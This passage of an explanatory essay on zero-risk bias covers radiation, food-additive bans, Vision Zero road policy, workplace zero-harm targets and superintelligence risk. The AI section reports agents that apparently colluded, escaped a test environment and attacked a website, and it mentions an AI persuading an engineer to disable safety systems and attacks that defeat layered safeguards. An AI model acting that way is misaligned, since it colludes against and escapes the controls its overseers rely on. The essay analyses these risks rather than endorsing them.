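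The dispute again involves adding up small risks across many people. Suppose 10 million people each receive an extra 0.1 millisieverts of radiation, a few per cent of what an average American gets from natural sources in a year. A common estimate puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, or 1 in 200,000 for each of these people. The linear model therefore predicts about 50 deaths from the extra dose, while a model with a threshold well above that dose predicts none.

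No study could detect 50 extra deaths among 10 million people, about a fifth of whom will die of cancer anyway. The best evidence comes from studies of larger doses. A 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, including among workers whose total exposure was below 100 milligrays. Some critics of the model expect no harm in that range. But even these workers' doses were often hundreds of times larger than the one in the example, and workers may differ in ways that researchers cannot measure.

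Regulators have to make an assumption about the effects of doses too low to study. If they wrongly assume a threshold, they will treat a real risk as zero, and if they wrongly keep the linear model, companies will spend money to prevent deaths that would never have happened.

### The case for zero rules

Supporters of the Delaney Clause can accept that some banned additives are nearly harmless. They defend the rule because of how regulators and companies behave under it.

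A ban is simple to enforce because once the FDA establishes that an additive causes cancer in animals, it does not need to estimate how much of it people eat or argue with the manufacturer about an acceptable risk. Exceptions take more work. In the dye case, the FDA had to pay for a risk assessment on top of the animal tests, so the judges doubted the exception would save the agency any effort.

A ban with a deadline may also push manufacturers to find a better substitute. They have little reason to replace a carcinogen while they can legally use a small amount of it. This argument is strongest when safer substitutes exist and the product matters little. Several members of Congress made this point about food colours in 1960, and Delaney thought the colours had no value except "eye appeal". The argument is weaker for pesticides, because a ban may lead to a more harmful substitute or a smaller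 harvest.

Many supporters of zero-risk laws also distrust risk estimates. Risk assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and officials under pressure may choose convenient ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, an attack on the EPA's pesticide policy, objected to giving a "highly politicized" agency broad discretion over which risks were negligible. Official figures can also be wrong, as in the benzene case, when government researchers incorrectly told OSHA that workers at two plants with high rates of leukaemia had generally breathed no more than 15 parts per million.

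This is partly a dislike of ambiguity, but it is also an argument about who should decide. A flat ban leaves officials nothing to bargain over, but it also stops them from correcting an obvious mistake, as it did the FDA with Red No. 3. A ban still depends on scientific judgement, because somebody must first decide whether a study shows that a substance causes cancer.

### Whether public bias produced these laws

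Psychologists often cite the Delaney Clause and Superfund as results of zero-risk bias, but this link is an inference. Surveys show that some people prefer to eliminate a risk, and the laws seem to reflect the same preference. This similarity does not show that the preference led to the laws.

The records of the debates suggest other causes. In 1960, Congress was alarmed about cancer, which was killing about 250,000 Americans a year, and the judges in the dye case thought it may have wanted to calm the public with a show of resolve. But Flemming's stated reason was that nobody knew what dose was safe. Many members also thought that people would lose little by doing without the banned colours, and if so, choosing zero risk was not zero-risk bias.

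Distrust of officials explains much of Superfund's strictness. According to Viscusi and Hamilton, Congress tightened the cleanup rules in 1986 after critics accused the EPA of making deals that were too favourable to polluters. Congress refused to require zero risk for workplaces in 1970 and for pesticides in 1996, so a constant public preference for zero risk cannot explain why only some laws require it.

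The public is also less attached to complete cleanup than the laws suggest. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1995), in *An Evaluation of Public Preferences for Superfund Site Cleanup*, showed more than 200 people five options for a polluted site, from doing nothing to removing all the waste. Nearly half of those asked about a landfill chose complete cleanup when it was cheap, but when its price rose to a more realistic $50 a month per household for ten years, the most popular choice became a soil cap with an underground barrier. People valued that option 70% to 90% as much as complete cleanup. This was a pilot study with imaginary payments, but it agrees with the landfill survey, in which few people ranked complete cleanup first when it prevented fewer cancers.

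Residents near a mine in Aspen, Colorado, voted against a complete cleanup. The cleanup would probably have exposed them to more danger than leaving the waste contained. House buyers also seem to respond to information about small risks. Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi (2002) found in *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk* that prices near waste sites rose slightly after the EPA published estimates showing that the cancer risks were low. If buyers had cared only about whether the risk was zero, the estimates should not have affected prices.

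Public feeling may still help keep a zero rule in place. Most people who commented on the petition to ban Red No. 3 supported it without offering evidence, and a politician who proposes to allow a little more of a carcinogen in food is easy to attack. But people who comment on food dyes are not typical of the public, and their comments don't show whether they wanted zero risk or saw no reason to eat the dye.

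## Zero deaths as a target on roads and at work

In October 1997, the Swedish parliament unanimously adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. Unlike the Delaney Clause, it doesn't ban whatever isn't risk-free, so Swedes could keep using dangerous roads while the government made them safer. Parliament set no date for reaching the goal.

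### Roads that allow for mistakes

Before 1997, Swedish road planning relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the deaths a measure would prevent against its cost and the time it would add to journeys. Vision Zero starts from the premise that preventable road deaths are never morally acceptable. The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk objected in 2005 that people accept deaths from skiing and swimming as part of activities they choose, and that driving is similar. But few people can avoid using the roads, and pedestrians can't choose how fast the cars around them go.

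The policy also changed who is responsible for safety. Earlier investigations had blamed road users for up to 95% of crashes, so governments concentrated on training and punishing them. Vision Zero gives ultimate responsibility to the people who design roads and vehicles. Drivers must still obey the law, but designers should expect some to break it and others to make mistakes, and should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. For example, Krafft and colleagues reported in 2006 that 82% of Swedish drivers wore a seat belt in cars without a seat-belt reminder, compared with 99% in cars with one.

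The engineering depends on how hard a blow the human body can survive. In 1999, Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Narelle Haworth proposed a maximum speed for each type of crash possible on a given road, assuming well-designed cars and drivers in seat belts.

| Crash that could happen | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits the side of another at a junction | 50 km/h |
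| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

Suppose a child steps into the road 13.5 metres ahead of a car. A driver going 30 km/h who takes one second to react can just stop in time on a dry road. A driver going 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres in that second, so the car hits the child before the driver brakes, with nearly three times the energy it would have at 30 km/h.

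Designers can therefore either lower the speed or make the crash impossible. On many rural roads, Sweden put a cable barrier between the two directions of traffic and marked out three lanes, with the middle one switching direction every few kilometres for overtaking. More drivers hit the barrier, but deaths on these roads fell by roughly three quarters. Similarly, roundabouts tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but the cars are going more slowly and far fewer people die.

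### How an unreachable goal can guide spending

A government can aim for zero deaths without paying extra to reach zero on any one road. A motorway would usually be safer than a three-lane road with a barrier, but it costs far more, so for the same money Sweden could put barriers on many more kilometres of road.

The county with three hazards could likewise adopt zero deaths as its goal and still divide its budget among all three, using the value it places on each death prevented to decide where to spend first. It would show zero-risk bias only if it spent everything on eliminating one hazard.

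Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) concluded in *Vision Zero* that the Swedish goal of that name was not irrational. Critics have called it irrational because Sweden will probably never reach it. The paper judged the goal by whether it can guide and motivate action. This requires a goal to be precise and motivating, and people must be able to measure their progress. It must also be possible to get closer to the goal, but not necessarily to reach it. Political movements have worked for centuries towards freedom and equality, which may also never be fully achieved.

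Vision Zero sets a goal of zero but no date for reaching it, so Sweden added interim targets. The first was to halve the 1996 death toll by 2007, to about 270, but 471 people died that year. Sweden met a later target of no more than 220 deaths in 2020, with 204, although the pandemic may have helped. Without the interim targets, the government could have described the 2007 toll as progress towards zero.

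It is harder to say whether an impossible goal motivates people. Psychologists have found that people try harder as a goal gets more difficult, until it seems so remote that they give up. In 2005, Roos and Nyberg interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians in charge of road safety. Most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought an impossible goal was meaningless, while others thought zero was the only morally acceptable goal.

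Numerical targets have better evidence behind them. Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy*, cite research in which such targets improved road safety, with ambitious targets improving it more than modest ones. They also report that Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001, but its first action plan had no numerical target for deaths and serious injuries because politicians did not support one.

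Elvebakk saw little difference between wanting to eliminate deaths and wanting to reduce them as far as possible, since either way people can only do their best. But the two aims may lead officials to treat a compromise differently. A government that sets an unemployment target usually decides first how much it can afford to do, and may be satisfied once it reaches the target. Police forces have limited budgets too, but nobody describes the remaining killings as the right number. If road planners think of road deaths as people think of killings, they have more reason to keep looking for cheaper ways to prevent them.

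### Elvik's warning about the last deaths

The Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999) that eliminating road deaths could raise the total number of deaths. Very expensive measures would leave society with less money to control other causes of death, and people with lower incomes tend to die younger.

Suppose every $20 million of lost income leads to one extra death somewhere. A road measure that costs $5 million per death prevented would prevent four deaths for each one it causes, while a measure that costs $60 million per death prevented would cause three deaths for each one it prevents. If a government starts with the cheapest measures, those it adopts as the toll approaches zero are more likely to cause more deaths than they prevent.

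The $20 million figure is the weak part of this argument, because nobody knows the true amount. Some of the money spent on a barrier becomes income for the people who build it, so the cost of a safety rule is not the same as a loss of national income. Richer countries also differ from poorer ones in many ways besides income that affect how long people live.

If hospitals could prevent more deaths with a road agency's money, a government that refused to move the money because it wanted to eliminate road deaths would show zero-risk bias on a national scale.

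This is a strong objection to unlimited spending, which Sweden never tried. Vision Zero took about ten years to lead to changes in the country's speed limits. Tingvall also allowed for cost when he wrote that planners should always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective measure would save as many. That rule helps planners choose between two ways of preventing the same deaths, but it doesn't limit how much they should spend. Elvik argued in 2003 that Sweden and Norway could improve safety more by setting priorities with cost-benefit analysis, which suggests that choosing the wrong measures was a more immediate problem than spending too much.

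### Road deaths since 1997

Road deaths in Sweden fell 62%, from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The number fell partly because Sweden has systematically excluded suicides from the count since 2010. Adding 30 suicides to the 2025 toll would make the fall 57%.

Neighbouring countries and Britain also made large improvements. Their 2025 rates in the next table are preliminary. The Danish rate comes from the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. The others use national death counts from Moja Norwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026), Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December* and Brake's *Numbers killed or seriously injured in crashes in Britain on the rise*.

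| Country | Deaths per million people, 1997 | Deaths per million people, 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 61 | 19 | 69% |
| Norway | 69 | 20 | 71% |
| Denmark | 93 | 23 | 75% |
| Finland | 85 | 32 | 62% |
| Great Britain | 64 | 23 | 64% |

Sweden had the lowest rate in 2025, but it also had the lowest in 1997. Norway, Denmark and Finland adopted similar visions, so they don't show what would have happened without one. Great Britain is a better comparison because it had no national goal of zero for most of this period and set percentage targets for the 2000s instead. Its rate fell almost as much as Sweden's.

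A single year's figure can be misleading in a small country. Norway had 87 deaths in 2024 and 111 in 2025, and its rate would have fallen by 77% with the 2024 figure.

Swedish road deaths were already falling before Vision Zero, so it would be wrong to credit the policy with the whole decline. Deaths fell from 772 in 1990 to 541 in 1997, or about 5% a year, compared with about 3.5% a year since. The slower decline doesn't show that the policy failed, because a recession had reduced traffic in the early 1990s and further improvements may be harder to make.

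We can be more confident about particular measures, such as the barriers, than about the goal that encouraged them. Elvik and Høye (2022) estimated in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* that deaths fell by 68.6% over those years. Elvik had warned in 1999 that Vision Zero might lead to more deaths, but in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, he and Nævestad considered it highly likely that designing roads around human error had contributed to faster progress in Norway. Their statistical models could not establish the cause.

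### Cities that reached zero and cities that only promised it

Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, had no road deaths between July 2024 and July 2025. In *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025), a city traffic engineer ranked the reduction of speed limits to 30 km/h first among the causes. That limit applied to more than half of the city's streets, and 60 fixed camera points, mostly on faster roads, helped enforce speed limits.

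A year without deaths also takes some luck. Helsinki had four road deaths in 2024. If that were the long-run average, the city would have a year without any about once in 55 years, or about once in seven if the average had fallen to two. The streets were clearly very safe, but a single death the next year would not mean they had become more dangerous. Finland as a whole had 180 road deaths in 2025, only one fewer than the year before.

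Since 2012, at least 68 US cities have pledged to eliminate road deaths, typically within 5 to 15 years. Los Angeles aimed to do so by 2025, but Smart Cities Dive reported that its road deaths rose from 240 in 2015 to 303 in 2024. That 26% increase compares with a 20% national increase between 2014 and 2024, according to federal figures cited in KFF Health News' *‘They Don’t Return Home’*. The European Road Safety Observatory's *Safe system approach* (2022) notes that some places adopting "vision zero" concentrate on winning public support rather than beginning with the idea of a road system that allows for mistakes.

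Other American cities did better. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025), an opinion article, reports that road deaths fell by nearly 40% in Orlando between 2020 and 2024 and that Hoboken, New Jersey, went eight years without one. Hoboken has about 60,000 people, so at New York City's death rate it would have about two road deaths a year, and eight years without any is unlikely to be chance. But Hoboken is small and dense, with few fast roads, and the examples in an article defending the policy are likely to be its best cases.

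New York's total road deaths fell by 12% between 2013 and 2023, while its pedestrian deaths fell by 45%. A comparison with nearby counties suggests that the city's programme reduced traffic injuries among low-income residents by 20% to 30%, but that the gain disappeared during the pandemic, perhaps because police issued fewer tickets. Relying heavily on the police also has drawbacks. Lee reported in 2018 that New York police had confiscated more than 900 electric bikes in a year, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, although there was little evidence that these workers were causing serious injuries.

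### Zero-harm programmes at work

Many employers have adopted a similar goal under names such as "zero harm" and "zero accidents". *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared large British building contractors with and without zero policies, using four years of official accident data. Workers on projects with a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. Sherratt and Dainty called this a possible "zero paradox" and urged caution in interpreting their findings.

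The death counts are small for such a comparison. According to CIOB's *Health and Safety*, annual deaths in the British construction industry ranged from 30 to 47 over five years, and only some occurred on large contractors' sites. If two equally safe groups of firms had 20 deaths between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. Firms with more dangerous projects may also be more likely to adopt a zero policy.

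Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently* raises another objection, that Sherratt and Dainty did not know how each site applied its policy. A firm that redesigned its scaffolding and one that only put up posters would both count as zero firms. The study is therefore weak evidence that zero policies cause accidents, though it does not support the claim that they prevent them either.

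How a firm rewards its workers may matter more than the slogan. Suppose 50 builders will each receive $200 if they report no injuries for a month. The first report costs the group $10,000, and later reports cost nothing. A worker who breaks a finger on the last day of a clean month would face great pressure not to report it. If the firm instead took $1,000 from a shared bonus for each reported injury, every report would cost the same. The first scheme adds a certainty premium to workers' pay, much like the extra that shoppers offered for a product with no risk.

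Zero targets could plausibly discourage the reporting of injuries, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Injury records are incomplete enough for this to matter. In 2008, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared what workers at 38 American construction contractors said about their injuries with the firms' official records. Firms with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and those with a good one had missed 47%. The study did not test zero targets, however. When the GAO reviewed safety bonuses in 2012, experts told it that rewarding low injury counts could discourage reporting, but the two studies it found on the question showed no such link.

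Hidden minor injuries can't easily explain Sherratt and Dainty's result, because a death is much harder for a firm to hide. But a clean record can distract managers from rarer and larger dangers. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people while company executives were visiting to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

Defenders such as Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision zero*, treat zero as a commitment to safety and health at work, not only a target for accident statistics. On this view, a manager who punishes workers for reporting injuries has misunderstood the idea. In a 2017 study of 27 European companies with zero-accident programmes, Zwetsloot, Kines and others also stressed commitment, communication and learning. But the study included only such companies, so it can't show whether they are safer than firms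 with ordinary targets.

In a later paper on building sites, *Zero-Risk Interpretation in the Level of Preventive Action Method Implementation*, Carpio-de los Pinos, González-García and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing a target of zero with a claim to have reached it. They argue that safety assessors should never rate the risk on a site as zero. Workers often saw little or no risk in situations that assessors considered extremely dangerous, and a form that allows a score of zero could reinforce that mistake.

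### When a zero target improves choices

A zero target is most useful when people have come to accept a level of harm as normal and there are still cheap ways to reduce it. Swedish engineers could find such measures because the goal covered every road death, without favouring the kind that was easiest to eliminate. With interim targets, they could then tell within a few years whether they were falling short. A target to eliminate deaths at one junction would be riskier, because officials could meet it by taking money from a more dangerous road.

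The effect of a zero target also depends on who can change the result. A road agency can lower a speed limit or install a barrier, but a builder who has already broken his finger can help his team reach zero only by hiding the injury. An employer can keep zero as its goal but pay bonuses for reporting hazards or repairing equipment.

An organisation can test whether a target of zero deaths is distorting its decisions by asking what it would do differently if the goal were one death a year. While hundreds of people are dying each year, a road agency should choose almost exactly the same measures for either goal. If changing the goal from zero to one would lead it to move money to a road where more people could be saved, the zero target has led the agency to save fewer lives than it could have.

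## Eliminating or reducing the risks of advanced AI

A road agency that misses a target of zero deaths can try again the next year, but some researchers fear that there will be no second attempt with advanced AI. They think companies may build superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. In a survey cited by *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. People who take such figures seriously disagree about whether to try to eliminate the danger or reduce it.

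### Prohibitions and proofs

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a ban on building superintelligence. They say that anyone who builds it with anything like present methods will lose control of it, no matter how careful they are. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor even fairly small clusters of the most powerful chips.

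In October 2025, a much broader group called for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its statement had more than 50,000 signatures by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Scientists can agree that something is safe enough without believing that the risk is zero, so a signatory might accept some residual risk.

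Another group of researchers hopes to build powerful systems that come with a proof of safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed AI with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
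- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model might include the generators, the cables and the demand for electricity. The specification might require that no hospital lose power for more than a minute. The verifier might prove that the yearly chance of breaking this rule is below one in a million. The proof wouldn't cover the AI persuading an engineer to switch off a safety system unless the model also described how engineers respond to persuasion.

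Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave Dalrymple a £59 million programme to develop the idea. Work on software, where the specification can be exact, has made real progress. In September 2025, Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and colleagues tested whether language models could write programs along with proofs that they met their specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in one programming language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% in another.

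Proving that a sorting program sorts correctly is much easier than proving that an AI will not harm anyone. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can measure or model the physical world well enough to extend strong guarantees to it. His objection is stronger for an AI that talks to millions of people than for a narrow system in controlled surroundings, such as a chip or a railway signal.

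### Safeguards, evaluations and a slower pace

AI developers mostly reduce risks only partially. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use other software to screen its answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. Suppose each layer stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. But if 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three layers, about 21 in 1,000 get through. Adding a fourth layer that the same trick defeats would barely help.

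Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do, and some write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers usually use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must add specified protections. The developer then doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster is, but also never says how much risk remains.

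Many organisations also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it raises the danger above some baseline. They use different baselines, and the choice can create a form of pseudocertainty. A model that is no more dangerous than its rivals may have a marginal risk of zero, even if all of them are dangerous. Small increases in risk from many companies can also add up to a large one, as with chemicals that each fall just below a regulator's threshold.

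By late 2026, some developers were also arguing for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that developers should pace their work, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). But companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report. Even testing a model can be dangerous. The same report describes how OpenAI's agents joined forces during tests, escaped from a restricted environment and attacked the website Hugging Face.

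Governments were divided. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead in AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced talks with the leading laboratories and international work on evaluations and early warning, as IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reported.

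### Two risks with different sizes

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks from AI: a 30% risk that people lose control of a superintelligence and a 5% risk that someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. A government can either eliminate the smaller risk or cut the larger one by a third, but not both.

| Plan | Risk of losing control | Risk from the weapon | Chance of surviving both |
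|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 5% | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% |
| Eliminate the smaller risk | 30% | 0% | 0.70 × 1 = 70% |
| Reduce the larger risk | 20% | 5% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |

A government that eliminated the weapon risk because it preferred to bring one risk to zero would leave humanity's chance of survival 6 percentage points lower than if it had reduced the larger risk instead. Even cutting the larger risk only to 26% would have been slightly better than eliminating the smaller one.

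A ban on superintelligence would target the larger risk in this example, so this is not an argument against one. A ban that worked perfectly would raise the chance of survival to 95%, but the weapon risk would remain, along with every danger unrelated to AI.

A guarantee can cover less than its description suggests. Suppose the 30% risk comes from two independent sources, a 20% risk from failures that engineers have included in their world model and a 12.5% risk from failures they have missed. A perfect proof would remove only the first, raising the chance of surviving all risks to 83%. A minister told that the system was "proven safe" might expect 95% and cancel the monitoring that could catch the other failures.

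People may also be drawn to all-or-nothing plans because the outcome seems all or nothing. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter reasons that either someone builds superintelligence or nobody does, so the core policy is "essentially binary". But a country can reduce the chance that superintelligence is built, or the chance that it goes wrong. Similarly, a surgeon has good reason to lower a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 5%, even though the patient will either survive or die.

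### Why a recurring risk is different

Eliminating a risk deserves extra weight when the risk would otherwise return again and again. Suppose a civilisation faces the same chance r of destruction in each of 100 periods. The number of periods it can expect to survive is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)¹⁰⁰

because it reaches the end of the second period only if it survives the first, and so on.

| Risk in each period | Expected periods survived |
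|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 95 |
| 0% | 100 |

Over 100 periods, cutting the risk per period from 20% to 10% adds 5 expected periods of survival, while cutting it from 10% to zero adds 91. Someone who only wants the civilisation to last therefore has good reason for a large certainty premium. Unlike the shoppers in Greensboro, she has little reason to care about reaching exactly zero, since a risk of 0.1% gives her an expected 95 of the 100 periods.

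The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should aim for "existential security", meaning that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. He put the risk for this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. Humanity can have lasting safety even if the risk never reaches zero. For example, if the risk started at 10% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 81% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

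David Thorstad, another philosopher, has questioned how much this argument can support. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) shows that eliminating the risk for one century is worth surprisingly little if the risk then returns to its old level. If every century is equally valuable, the gain is one century's worth of value, whatever the risk was. With a risk of 20% per century, for example, the expected number of centuries survived rises only from 4 to 5. The enormous benefits that people often claim for preventing extinction therefore depend on the risk falling soon and staying low. Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting this, such as the hope that economic growth or settlements on other planets will make humanity safe.

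He has also criticised calculations that leave out other risks. Suppose AI and everything else each carry a 10% risk of extinction per period. Humanity would then survive about 4 periods on average. Eliminating the AI risk forever would raise this to 9, far short of the 100 periods in the table, because the other risk remains.

Supporters of Ord's view could reply that a well-controlled superintelligence might also reduce the other risks. If so, humanity would gain most by eventually building one safely, which favours a prohibition that can be lifted, like the one in the 2025 statement, over a permanent one. A prohibition also carries a recurring risk of collapse. If a treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would last about 50 years on average, which might give researchers enough time to find a more lasting solution.

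### Allowing for the chance of failure

An elimination strategy has to work before anyone benefits from it. In the example with two risks, reducing the loss-of-control risk from 30% to 20% is as good as a treaty that has a one-in-three chance of eliminating it and otherwise leaves it at 30%, because both give an average risk of 20%. If the partial measure might also fail, a treaty that is less likely to succeed can match it. For example, safeguards with a 60% chance of achieving their reduction are as good as a treaty with a 20% chance of success.

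Failure can also increase the risk. If careful companies obeyed a treaty while reckless ones carried on in secret, the risk might rise to 35%. The treaty would then need about a 43% chance of success to match safeguards certain to cut the risk to 20%. Safeguards can raise the risk too, if they make a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

People who agree on all this arithmetic can still support different policies. Suppose a treaty has an even chance of eliminating the risk and otherwise changes nothing. A pessimist thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of causing extinction and that safeguards could lower that only to 85%. An optimist thinks the risk is 5% and that safeguards could lower it to 1%.

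| Risk that remains on average | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 85% | 1% |
| With the treaty | 47.5% | 2.5% |

The pessimist should support the treaty and the optimist should support safeguards, although both want only to minimize the chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the pessimist, so their support for a ban isn't evidence of zero-risk bias. Nor does supporting safeguards show that a person is free of the bias. To test for it, an experimenter would have to get people to accept the same figures for each plan and then ask them to choose between the plans.

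### What risk people say they would accept

No published experiment seems to have asked people to choose between eliminating one AI risk and reducing the total risk by more. An experimenter could use the 30% and 5% risks, showing half of the participants the two risks separately and the other half only the overall chance of survival. If more people in the first group chose to eliminate the smaller risk, the way the risks were described would have caused the difference.

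Polls show broad support for caution about AI, but the level of support depends on the question. In a US poll that Hardin reports, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% supported prohibiting it until then and 9% were opposed. Both polls came from campaigns for stricter rules. When Politico asked Americans in September 2026 whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

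The Politico poll offers weak evidence that many people don't insist on zero risk. Of the 2,064 respondents, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some may have been undecided, and others may have doubted that a pause would work. IrtaFax adds that nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

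None of these questions measures how large a risk respondents would accept. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the superintelligence statement, most Americans wanted expert-level AI either never built or delayed until someone had confirmed that it was controllable and safe. Some respondents might have taken "safe" to mean no risk at all, and others as safe as flying. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards, which could be strict or lenient.

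Developers don't seem to have filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company zero on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk because it found no evidence that the company had consulted either.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the lowest chance of doom at which it would be unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people replied, and they disagreed about what counted as doom. One person, who answered 80%, thought an AI that took power would probably still help people end poverty and ageing.

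A commenter objected that the question amounts to asking how many people you are willing to kill on average. A 0.01% risk of extinction corresponds to about 800,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. The organiser replied that doing without AGI could also lead to deaths, if AGI would have reduced poverty or prevented an engineered pandemic. The commenter also thought that nobody has the right to take such a gamble on everyone else's behalf. This second objection is about consent, so a better estimate of the risk would not answer it.

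The economist Charles Jones showed in 2024 that how much extinction risk a society should accept from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth accepting for very rapid growth. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk is far lower. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about the distant future would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a tiny long-run risk of extinction, especially if AI made the economy grow quickly. The planner is cautious because so much is at stake, and places no special value on reducing the risk to zero.

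### How safe a self-driving car must be

In 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether traffic risks of different sizes were acceptable. Some people considered human drivers and others considered self-driving cars. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents would find the risk acceptable only if it were about a hundredth of the present traffic risk.

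This standard is strict but still leaves some risk, and the demand for it has explanations unrelated to certainty. In 2021, Azim Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with 4,566 people and traced extreme safety demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. If a woman thinks she has half as many crashes as the average driver, a car that is 40% safer than average will seem more dangerous to her than driving herself. Her demand for a safer car follows from that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

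Waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect can lead to more deaths. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Waiting did not save more lives in any of their long-run scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

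The result depends on engineers being able to learn from each crash and fix the next car. If the first failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could learn from it, so early release would lose that advantage. The comparison with cars is closer for AI systems whose mistakes are limited and easy to reverse.

### Whether language models show the certainty effect

People increasingly ask language models for advice, so it matters whether the models react to certainty as people do. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on hundreds of variations of Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem.

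The researchers scored each model by how much more often it chose the smaller prize when that prize was certain than when both options were risky. A score of 0 means no difference. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would have scored 0.45.

| Model family | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24, then 0.67 in a later version |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

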